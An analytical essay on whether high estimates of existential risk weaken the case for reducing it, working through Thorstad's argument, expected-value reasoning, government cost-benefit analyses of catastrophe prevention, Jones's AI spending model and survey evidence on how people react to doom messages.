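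The pessimist's expected risk of 20% a century for ever is far above both thresholds. But Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions that favour ordinary charity. If Q is about 6 billion, roughly its value today, the Earth-bound threshold implies that $1 million raises the chance of survival by only about one in fifty trillion. Thornley reports a less cautious case, in which the money raises that chance by one in ten billion and the later civilisation supports a hundred times as much value as Earth does now. The threshold then rises to about 0.006 per year, equivalent to 45% a century. On these numbers, the research could beat ordinary charity even if the distant future were more dangerous than Thorstad's pessimist expects, though its value would be far from astronomical.

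Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the model itself. Suppose someone gives the space-settlement model a one in 1,000 chance of being right. If it is right, they give a one in 1,000 chance that r is at most one in a million per year, and a one in a million chance that the average star will support at least 10^25 lives at a time. The research then has more than a hundred billion times the expected value of the health programmes. But together these three guesses imply a one in a trillion chance of the outcome that produces nearly all of that value.

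Tarsney therefore concludes that uncertainty makes the case for longtermism robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that it may depend on plausible, though far from obvious, empirical claims if they are unwilling to stake everything on tiny probabilities. There is little evidence for those claims. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts for more than a century ahead that could show how accurate such judgements are, and all the probabilities in the example concern much longer periods.

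### When a higher estimate backfires

If some credence in later safety is enough, arguing that the risk is high need not weaken the case for reducing it. Let c be the credence that the risk will fall to the post-peril level after N dangerous centuries. Unless c is tiny, most of the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f comes from

c × fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) V_SAFE

If two centuries are dangerous, raising the estimate of r from 2% to 20% increases r(1 − r) from 0.0196 to 0.16, which makes a given proportional cut about eight times as valuable. The argument for the higher estimate undermines the case for prioritising risk reduction only if it also lowers c by a factor of more than about eight, for example from 40% to below 5%.

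If c does not change, the higher estimate multiplies the value of the same proportional cut by the following factors. c would have to fall by the same factor to cancel the gain. A factor below 1 means that the higher estimate makes the cut less valuable even if c does not change.

| Dangerous centuries | Risk raised from 2% to 20% | Risk raised from 10% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
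| 5 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Arguing that the risk is 20% backfires much more easily when people already believe it is 10%. If they expect five dangerous centuries, the argument backfires once it lowers their credence in later safety by more than about a fifth.

An argument about one temporary danger may leave c, the credence in later safety, almost unchanged, but a claim that people will always invent new ways to destroy themselves could lower it sharply. If that claim raised someone's estimate of the current risk from 2% to 20% but lowered c from 40% to 2%, a given proportional cut in the current risk would lose more than half its value.

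The claim could also leave people expecting a smaller drop in risk. If they still gave safety a 40% chance, but now expected the risk to fall to 0.1% a century instead of 0.01%, V_SAFE would be a tenth as large, which would outweigh the eightfold gain. The argument therefore weakens the case for reducing risk only if it lowers the product of c and V_SAFE by more than the factor in the table. Few people could say confidently whether an argument had changed their credence from 8% to 1%, or their estimate of the post-peril risk by a factor of ten.

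All of this applies to projects that cut risk by a fixed proportion. If a project instead cuts risk by a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk estimate does not make the cut larger, and its value depends on (1 − r)^(N − 1), the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. With two dangerous centuries, raising the risk from 2% to 20% lowers this chance from 98% to 80%, so the cut loses about a fifth of its value even if c does not change. With five dangerous centuries, it loses more than half.

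### Shedding zeros

Thorstad's main answer to the appeal to small credences is that its defenders can't keep using it, because each discount shrinks longtermism's advantage. In the comment that accepted the arithmetic, Thorstad imagined somebody who thinks the best work on the long-term future is 10^15 times as valuable as the best work on present problems. If this person gives the time of perils hypothesis a credence of one in 100,000, the advantage falls to 10^10. Doubts about the right moral theory might reduce it tenfold, and the possibility that the future will be bad might do so again, leaving 10^8. Longtermism might survive all this, but there would be much less room for further discounts.

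This works well against anyone who answers each objection separately by saying that a small credence is enough. Ord suggested that even a one in a million chance of risk falling to the level of the safest species would be enough for Bostrom's argument, though his own best guess was much higher. At those odds, the hundred million lives in Bostrom's claim become a hundred. The opening example leaves even less room for small credences. A 1% credence reduces the contribution from the chance of safety to 1.7v, and another reduction of the same size would bring it below the Simple Model's 0.1v.

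However, the concessions are not always independent. An AI that protects people permanently might also help them settle other star systems, so the future is more likely to be large if it is safe. Someone who gives safety and a vast population a 1% chance each might reasonably give the combination a 0.5% chance. Multiplying the two credences as if they were independent would give 0.01%, which is 50 times too low.

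Thorstad adds that reaching a period of low risk is worth much less if the risk rises again every so often. More recently, Thorstad has emphasised how much the strong version of the hypothesis claims, including that risk falls by a factor of 10,000 or more and stays low for perhaps a million years. A pessimist already accepts that the risk is high now, but the other claims need evidence, and a defender who just assigns the whole hypothesis a probability of 1% has not provided any. The objection shows that defenders have to argue for the credence they use, though it doesn't show that the right credence is tiny.

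### Minute chances of vast value

Ord suggested that critics would do better to question expected value itself. He thought estimates like Millett and Snyder-Beattie's might be about right as averages, while getting much of their value from very unlikely outcomes. In the nautilus example, for instance, humanity gains nothing from the comparison in 399 cases out of 400. Even Shulman thought there was a good reason not to call the future 50 orders of magnitude more important than the present, since people might live in a simulation that somebody could shut down.

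Philosophers call this kind of reasoning Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven justifies believing in God. A standard objection is that some other god might punish believers, and Thorstad makes a similar point about the future. It is easy to invent outcomes with enormous stakes, such as a dictator called Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time, but high stakes are no reason to give each of them a 1% chance. This shows that high stakes alone don't justify including a scenario in the calculation. There is a better case for including lasting safety than Carol's dictatorship, since most people want to survive and many will work to make lasting safety happen.

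A 1% chance of lasting safety is not minute, but the chance that a particular project will make the difference is very small. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. They point out that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride, although the risk of death on such a ride is about one in a million.

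If lasting safety has a 1% chance, the chance that the $1 billion secures a very long future is about one in ten million. Whether that is too small to count depends on the threshold, and Thorstad lists some proposals. The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet would have ignored chances of around one in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel those of around one in a million, so both would dismiss this one. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets the threshold at five in 10^16, which is 200 million times smaller than one in ten million. Thorstad argues that enough further doubts, moral as well as factual, could push the chance of the best scenarios below even Monton's threshold.

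Any such limit also has the odd result that whether to fund a programme can depend on who is paying. If a government spends the $1 billion, its chance of securing a long future is one in ten million. If a thousand donors each give $1 million to the same programme, each has about a one in ten billion chance of making the difference. Under a limit between those two probabilities, the government should fund the programme and every donor should ignore it.

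## Benefits to people alive today and the cost of reducing risk

In the calculations so far, most of the value of reducing existential risk comes from people who do not exist yet. But a catastrophe that killed everybody would also kill the eight billion people alive now, and preventing their deaths may be reason enough to prioritise reducing the risk. This reply does not depend on the future being long or safe, or on any view about how to weigh tiny chances of vast value.

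### Counting only present people

Suppose a catastrophe has probability r and would kill P people. Reducing r by a proportion f then saves f × r × P lives in expectation. With a population of 8 billion, a 10% proportional cut saves 16 million lives if the risk is 2% and 160 million if it is 20%. The same proportional cut is ten times as valuable at the higher risk, as the usual argument for prioritisation assumes. Removing one percentage point of risk saves 80 million lives in either case.

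In the far-future models, high risk lowered the value of survival because it shortened survivors' expected future. It barely lowers that value for people alive today, whose futures are short anyway. Someone with 40 years left to live loses, on average, less than two of them to a constant extinction risk of 20% a century, and about two months to a risk of 2%. This reduces the advantage in the example only from 10 times to about 9.6 times.

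The formula exaggerates the benefit to people alive today if r is the risk for a whole century, because a catastrophe in 2095 would kill few of them. Using the risk over a shorter period gives a more accurate estimate.

### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution, over a ten-year period. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity later recovers. They use Ord's estimates that the risk over the next hundred years is 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the total is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten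 years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose measures including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network to detect new pathogens in waste water, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion over ten years, and they put the total at less than $400 billion. They assume that the measures would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

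Shulman and Thornley put a price on this using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, and the bottom of its range is about $7 million. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 Americans in expectation, which is worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million per life. They then assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate that agencies use, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

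| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.1-point cut, counting all Americans | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5-point cut, otherwise the same | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | $8 trillion | 20 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate of the reduction, and they describe the ratio in the third row more cautiously as "over 5". All the figures exclude benefits to people in other countries.

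A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the decade's risk. If the measures removed the same share whatever the level of risk, they would be worth their cost only if the risk were at least 11% a century. At 2% a century, they would cost several times more than their benefits were worth. An advocate who makes this argument therefore has good reason to show that the risk is high.

The size of the reduction is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley support the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking us to imagine a great many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and to consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems a modest claim. A reduction of 0.5 percentage points would be more than a quarter of the total risk, and it is hard to see how the measures would achieve it. About $300 billion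 of the itemised $320 billion goes on pandemics, but Ord's 3% risk per century is equivalent to only 0.3% per decade. Even if the money eliminated that risk, the other 0.2 points would have to come from the $20 billion or less for AI and nuclear weapons. Shulman and Thornley point out, though, that Ord's figure covers only pandemics that permanently end humanity's prospects, so the risk of one that kills 5 billion people is higher.

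The spending on pandemics can also be justified without estimating existential risk. Shulman and Thornley cite one calculation that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. Pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century, so this reduction would mean preventing one in five of them.

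### Spending on AI as a share of the economy

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks a similar question about AI alone and begins with the same kind of arithmetic. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a danger that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

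In Jones's model, the danger from AI arrives once, after ten years, and people decide what share of their income to spend on reducing it in the meantime. If they spend the equivalent of s years of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

(1 − φ)δ + φδ(1 − ξ)^s

where δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable part that one full year's GDP would remove. In the main case δ is 1%, while φ and ξ are both one half. Future generations count for nothing. Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

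These results, from the March 2025 version, are hard to reconcile with the paper's own value of a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000, but cutting the chance of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model values a life at 180 times one year's consumption but measures spending in units of ten years' income, which makes the benefit look ten times too large.

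With matching units, Jones's formula gives the same shares of GDP at ten times the risk:

| Share of GDP per year | Risk in the paper | Risk with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |

In the corrected model, the best amount to spend at a risk of 1% is zero, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Jones chose 1% as a conservative figure and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those questions were not limited to the next ten years, however. Very large spending could still be right for someone who believes those answers. The correction makes the conclusion depend much more on the risk being high.

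The result also depends on how much it costs to reduce risk. In the main case, spending a full year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, reduces risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley expect a comparable reduction to cost far less. If spending a tenth of a year's GDP were enough to remove half of the removable risk, the corrected formula would recommend spending about 2% of GDP a year even at a risk of 1%.

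The interests of present people can also favour taking risks. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. People who care little for extra consumption once they are comfortable would accept a chance of at most about 2%. If the AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, the same people might accept 25%. Someone who counts only present lives has no reason to think death from AI is worse than death from cancer, so they would care about the total chance of dying, whatever the cause. This reasoning would support paying for safety research, but it might not support delaying a technology that could save many people alive today.

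### Compared with the best charities

Thorstad does not dispute such arguments. He accepts in *High risk, low reward* that some efforts may be so cost-effective that their benefits to people alive today justify them, and that his models do little to challenge such efforts. It is still unsettled whether a value that is large but not, in Ord's word, "overwhelming" is enough to make reducing existential risk a top priority.

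A policy can pass a government's cost-benefit test without being the most cost-effective way to save lives. On the cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley's measures cost about $2.2 million for each American life they save. That is low by the Department of Transportation's standards, but Thorstad cites GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria.

The comparison is fairer if it counts lives saved worldwide. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. Cutting it by 0.5 points saves 25 million, at $16,000 each. To match bed nets, the $400 billion package would have to cut the risk by 1.6 points, which is most of the decade's risk. Bed nets also save mainly young children, who have more years left to live than the average victim of a global catastrophe.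 If only present people count, the package as a whole is therefore a worse use of a donor's money than the best global health charities.

Some parts of the package could do much better. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At $5,000 per life, that spending has to save 2 million people, which requires lowering the decade's risk by 0.04 percentage points. Ord's 10% per century is equivalent to about 1% per decade, so the money would have to remove about 4% of the risk from AI. This seems possible, though nobody has shown it. If the risk from AI were a tenth as high, the same $10 billion would have to remove about 40% of it, which is much less plausible. Whether AI safety work saves more lives per dollar than bed nets can therefore depend on how high the risk is, even for somebody who gives no weight to future generations.

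This supports prioritising particular projects, and only while they remain cheap. Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019 and spending to reduce catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, basing the second figure on Ord's estimate for 2020. Because so little is being spent, the first few billion dollars could fund the best opportunities. Measures funded after that tend to achieve less.

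One reason is that measures overlap. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a detection network would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other would reduce it by only a quarter of a point for the same money.

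Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as governments devoted to the far future. They may be right that the best measures would pass both tests, but they give no figures for how much risk would remain. The two approaches would fund different things. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%, so preventing nuclear war matters much more to present people than to someone concerned mainly with extinction. The reverse is true of bunkers from which a few survivors could rebuild, since they would save hardly anybody alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these according to what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans would each give $5, that would provide $1.65 billion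 a year.

The benefits to people alive today therefore support spending a good deal more on reducing existential risk than governments did when those estimates were made, though not unlimited amounts. They give donors no general reason to choose existential risk over global health.

### The price of a percentage point

These comparisons all depend on how much risk a given sum removes, which the far-future models leave out. A commenter on the 2022 forum version of the argument complained that Thorstad's model makes strong assumptions about the cost of safety, and noted that engineers often reduce the chance of failure in aircraft and computers by enormous factors. Thorstad agreed that it would be valuable to model explicitly how resources affect safety.

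Pessimists could still have a strong case for prioritising existential risk reduction if high risks take less effort to reduce. Thorstad acknowledges this possibility in a footnote to *Three mistakes*, writing that a lower background risk might make existential risk less tractable, so the same effort would achieve less. The same effort would then achieve more when risk is higher, and this gain might outweigh the loss from a shorter future.

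Whether a high risk weakens the case for reducing it depends on which later centuries are dangerous. Suppose someone raises their estimate of the risk from 2% to 20%. The table shows how many times as many percentage points of risk the same budget must now remove for the work to be worth as much as before. The rows for temporary danger count only the value of reaching safety.

| What the benefit depends on | Increase needed to break even |
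|---|---|
| People alive today only | 1.04 times |
| Safety after this century | none |
| Safety after two dangerous centuries | 1.2 times |
| Safety after five dangerous centuries | 2.3 times |
| Constant risk, constant value | 10 times |
| Constant risk, value growing linearly | 100 times |

A budget that removes the same proportion of the risk at any level removes ten times as many percentage points when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%. Shulman and Thornley's overlapping measures work this way, because each halves whatever risk the other leaves. This tenfold difference is more than enough in the first four rows and exactly enough in the fifth, the Simple Model.

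The test is much harder to meet if the risk is constant and value grows. If $1 billion would remove a tenth of a percentage point from a 2% risk, it would have to remove 10 points from a 20% risk to be worth as much, which is half of the risk instead of a twentieth. This could happen if the larger danger came from one careless practice that a cheap rule would stop, but a high risk does not in itself make it likely.

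The reason a risk estimate is high matters more than the estimate itself. If a danger is large because people have neglected it, money spent on reducing it should achieve more. But a danger can also be large because governments and companies have already tried the obvious measures and failed. The same commenter expected a rich civilisation to keep buying safety until the next precaution cost more than it was worth. Any large risk that remained would then be expensive to reduce.

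Some very high risks are also hard to reduce because a partial solution achieves little. If thousands of people could each build a lethal virus, stopping half of them might leave a catastrophe almost as likely as before. Suppose that each of 1,000 people has an independent 1% chance of releasing one this century. The chance of a catastrophe is then more than 99.99%, and stopping 500 of them lowers it only to 99.3%. If there were only 20 such people, the chance would be 18%, and stopping ten of them would lower it to under 10%. Stopping 500 people would presumably cost far more than stopping ten, yet it would reduce the risk by less than one percentage point instead of more than eight.

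In Jones's formula, spending affects only φδ, the part of the risk that money can remove. If new evidence raises the total risk from 10% to 20% but nobody can reduce the extra risk, φ falls by half and the recommended spending stays the same. A higher estimate strengthens the case for spending on behalf of people alive today only if some of the additional risk can be reduced at a reasonable cost.

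## Whether believing in high risk weakens the will to prevent it

A cost-benefit calculation can show that people have reason to pay for prevention, but they may still not pay for it. Someone who believes that humanity has a high chance of dying out might donate money, join a campaign or change career to help prevent it. Or they might decide that there is little point in planning for a future that probably won't come. If giving up is the more common reaction, high estimates could hold back prevention even when the case for it is strong.

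### Why extinction risk makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a high risk of extinction would make even perfectly rational people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

Their model gives each person a chance m of dying from ordinary causes in each period, which we can take to be a year, and gives humanity a chance M of going extinct. A benefit that arrives later is worth less because the person may not live to enjoy it. The discount factor is the number by which its value is multiplied for each year of delay. For a selfish individual, it is

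(1 − M)(1 − m)

If m is 2% and M is 1%, a benefit one year away is worth about 97% as much as the same benefit today. Selfish people treat the two risks alike because either would kill them.

Many people also care about their descendants, so Growiec and Prettner consider a dynasty whose members all count equally. Each year a fraction m of them die, but new members arrive at a birth rate b, and the discount factor becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). If the dynasty's size stays constant, births exactly make up for deaths and the last two terms cancel, which leaves

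1 − M

Someone who plants an orchard and dies before it bears fruit may have grandchildren to eat the fruit, but extinction would leave no grandchildren. If people care only about passing on their genes, children only partly offset ordinary deaths, since each child carries about half of a parent's genes. But the risk of extinction counts in full in every version of the model with an uncertain date of extinction.

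Learning that extinction is more likely should therefore make people at least as impatient as learning of an equal increase in their own risk of death, and more impatient if they care about their descendants. Growiec and Prettner infer that people would also become less willing to invest in preventing extinction. Less prevention would raise the risk, which would make people even more impatient. Growiec and Prettner offer this as one explanation for why the world invests so little in preventing catastrophes such as pandemics.

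### Why prevention differs from other investments

The weak step in the argument is the one from impatience to less prevention. *The Paradox of Doom* derives discount rates but does not model how much people choose to spend on prevention. A higher extinction risk makes a new railway less worth building, because people are less likely to be around to use it. The higher risk makes survival less valuable for the same reason, but it also means there is more danger for a preventive project to remove.

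The paper's own discount factors are enough to work out the missing step. Suppose that every year of life has the same value. Counting this year, a dynasty's expected future is then worth 1/M years, and a selfish individual's is worth 1/(m + M − mM) years. The table measures each benefit in years of life at today's level, with m at 2%:

| Benefit | Dynasty, extinction risk 0.1% a year | Dynasty, 1% a year | Individual, 0.1% a year | Individual, 1% a year |
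|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something worth one year of life, received in 50 years | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Cutting this year's extinction risk by a tenth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| Cutting the risk by a tenth in every year | 111 | 11 | 0.22 | 1.1 |

Everybody cares less about the distant benefit when the risk is higher, as Growiec and Prettner say. But the dynasty values a one-year cut in risk exactly as much as before, for the same reason as in the Simple Model. It values a lasting cut only a tenth as much as before, so the paradox does hold in that case. Selfish individuals, whose futures are short anyway, value both cuts more when the risk is higher.

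Few people are as patient as this dynasty, which would not discount the future at all if extinction were impossible. Growiec and Prettner leave other sources of impatience out of the model for brevity. They cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future at about 33% a year on average, and note that macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. If the dynasty discounted the future at 5% a year on top of the extinction risk, raising that risk from 0.1% to 1% would make the lasting cut about seven times as valuable, instead of a tenth as valuable. The paradox is therefore mainly a problem for people who give the far future nearly full weight, and Thorstad's argument already applies to them.

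The extra impatience would also be slight at the level of risk in Thorstad's illustration. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.2% a year, which would raise a 5% discount rate to 5.2%. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is nearly 7% a year, which would give someone who expected it a much better reason to spend their savings.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believed that a particular measure would lower the risk could approve it and become more patient at the same time. But hardly anybody pays for prevention without thinking it has some chance of working, so the exception covers most of the spending in dispute.

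The argument is also a poor explanation of present neglect. Growiec and Prettner observe that political decisions seem to treat extinction risk as almost zero. If policymakers believe the risk is that low, it cannot be making them impatient, and that belief is enough to explain why they spend so little on reducing it.

Jones models how much to spend on AI safety, and in the model a higher risk from AI makes that spending more worthwhile. Other existential risks would enter separately, through the discount factor, and would make the spending less worthwhile. When Jones let the risk from AI vary between 0% and 10% instead of 0% and 2%, average optimal spending rose from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP. The mismatch of units in the paper inflates both figures, but correcting it would not reverse the increase.

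### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Some evidence suggests that fear of catastrophe makes people less patient. Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 mostly rich countries from 1981 to 1984. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower, after controlling for other influences on saving.

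Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, found a similar pattern among individuals. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, and by 1989 only 29% did. In the telephone surveys they used, from April and October 1990, people more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money, even after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

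These are correlations, and 19 countries is a small sample. People who expect a nuclear war may also expect to survive it with worthless savings, which would be a reason to spend now even without any risk of extinction. More importantly, saving less does not mean doing less to prevent war. Someone could stop saving for retirement and give the money to a disarmament campaign. The early 1980s, when fear of war was high, were also years of mass protest against nuclear weapons.

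### How people connect risk with priority

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to be told that extinction is either unlikely or very likely, and then measured what each group would give up to prevent it. The available studies test parts of the question.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports their five studies, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American estimate of the risk this century was 5%, but participants thought it would have to be around 30% for prevention to come first. By their own account, a higher estimate would make them care more. Thorstad's illustrative 20% and Ord's one in six are below that threshold.

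People are not always good at predicting how they would react to alarming news, and someone who names 30% as a threshold has not had to give anything up. Coleman and colleagues also found that reasoned arguments did little to change how highly people ranked extinction prevention against other problems. If that holds outside the studies, high estimates may do little to motivate or discourage people.

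In March 2026, an audience at Harvard heard a sustained argument that the risk from superhuman AI is very high, during a talk and a two-sided conversation about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave the audience the same survey before and after. Among the 89 people who completed both, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

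So these people did not become less concerned as their estimates rose, even at a level that most pessimists would consider extreme. But the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers had co-written the book. Since 93% already agreed, the event had little room to increase support, and the change amounts to two or three people. Among those who had been largely unfamiliar with the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while no self-described expert raised theirs and 20% lowered them.

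The survey's wording may also matter. Its question was about the risk if AI development continues unimpeded, which implies that stopping or slowing development would reduce that risk. Hearing that there is a 70% chance of disaster unless people act could have a very different effect from hearing that there is a 70% chance whatever they do.

### Headlines about AI catastrophe

It is easy to agree that something is a priority, so it helps to separate concern, support for policies, and action that requires sacrifice. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a psychology paper from the Cold War, similarly separates people's estimates of the danger, their emotions and policy preferences, and their actions. It also contrasts ordinary citizens with antinuclear activists and survivalists. A survivalist preparing to live through a war may be as afraid of it as an activist trying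 to prevent it.

The largest experiments on existential risk from AI are mainly about how serious people think the danger is. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

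The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The increase on a ten-point scale in the third experiment was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such stories distract people from the harm that AI already does. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, the change was small, not statistically significant, and in the opposite direction. Participants in every group of that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

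The results are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about other problems with AI, but they do not show whether the headlines make anyone more willing to prevent a catastrophe. The researchers also measured support for AI regulation and whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article's main text reports only ratings of the risks. The experiments also did not compare high and low probabilities of extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, adds that stories about extinction could still affect what institutions fund and regulate, whatever their effect on public attention.

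A change in concern may be a poor predictor of action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 people talked with AI models that tried to change their attitudes or behaviour. The conversations could raise the rate at which people signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no evidence of a correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. All eight strategies aimed at behaviour changed it more than the strategy that was most effective at changing attitudes. The conversations were not specifically about extinction, but the results are a reason not to infer donations or petition signatures from changes in perceived risk.

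### A gloomy message about climate change

The best test of whether a frightening message leads to action comes from climate change research. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One message presented facts about the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

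The researchers then measured four things: belief in climate change, support for nine climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. In the task, participants could search through up to eight pages of numbers, and the researchers paid for a real tree to be planted for every page they completed. These are the results for the gloomy message:

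| What the researchers measured | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|
| Willingness to share climate information | 12.1% higher, the largest increase from any message |
| Support for climate policies | Lower among people with low to moderate initial belief in climate change |
| Trees planted | Lower |

The message made people more willing to do an easy task but less willing to do a tiresome one. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that it might have made planting a tree seem futile against such a large problem. They also suggest that participants may have run out of patience with the survey, because the messages and exercises that reduced tree planting took the longest. Some of the reductions remained when the researchers adjusted for the time taken.

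Despair also cannot easily explain why some of the more hopeful exercises had the same effect. Tree planting fell after people read an invitation to join their fellow citizens in reducing emissions, and after they wrote a letter to a child about what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. Yet the letter exercise increased policy support more than any other, by 2.6 percentage points.

Even without any message, the group that believed more strongly in climate change did not do more to address it. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, used data from 60 of the countries. In the control group, the more liberal half of participants scored 80.7 out of 100 for belief in climate change and the more conservative half scored 74.2, but the liberals completed an average of 5.02 pages of the tree-planting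 task and the conservatives 5.09. People may plant trees for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they think climate change is.

There are several reasons not to apply these results directly to existential risk. The gloomy message described the damage from climate change and did not vary the probability of extinction. Average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, whereas most people think extinction this century is unlikely and may never have considered how to prevent it. Climate policy also divides people politically, so sceptics may have reacted against a message they associated with the other side. Finally, a single tree obviously makes almost no difference to the climate, while a donor or voter might think that a well-chosen safety programme could make a large difference to existential risk.

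The results show that the same message can increase one kind of support and reduce another. So even if people reported more concern in a survey after a warning about extinction, they might still do less to prevent it when acting takes effort. But the fall in tree planting is weak evidence that such a warning would have this effect.

### Whether people think they can help

Fatalism seems more likely when people believe that they have no influence over the outcome. Researchers at the University of British Columbia found that Americans' beliefs about the end of the world were strongly linked to how they respond to dangers such as pandemics, nuclear conflict and new technologies. The researchers measured five aspects of these beliefs, including how soon people expect the end and whether they think humans will cause it, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*.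 Someone who expects climate change to end the world is likely to view environmental policy very differently from someone who expects the end to come through divine prophecy.

PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* reports that the researchers rejected the idea that anyone who expects the world to end will give up on the future. Some doomsday movements have led to revolutions, while others have encouraged followers to wait passively. The study did not manipulate anyone's beliefs, so it cannot show that those beliefs caused the responses, but it suggests that two people with the same estimate of the risk could react in opposite ways.

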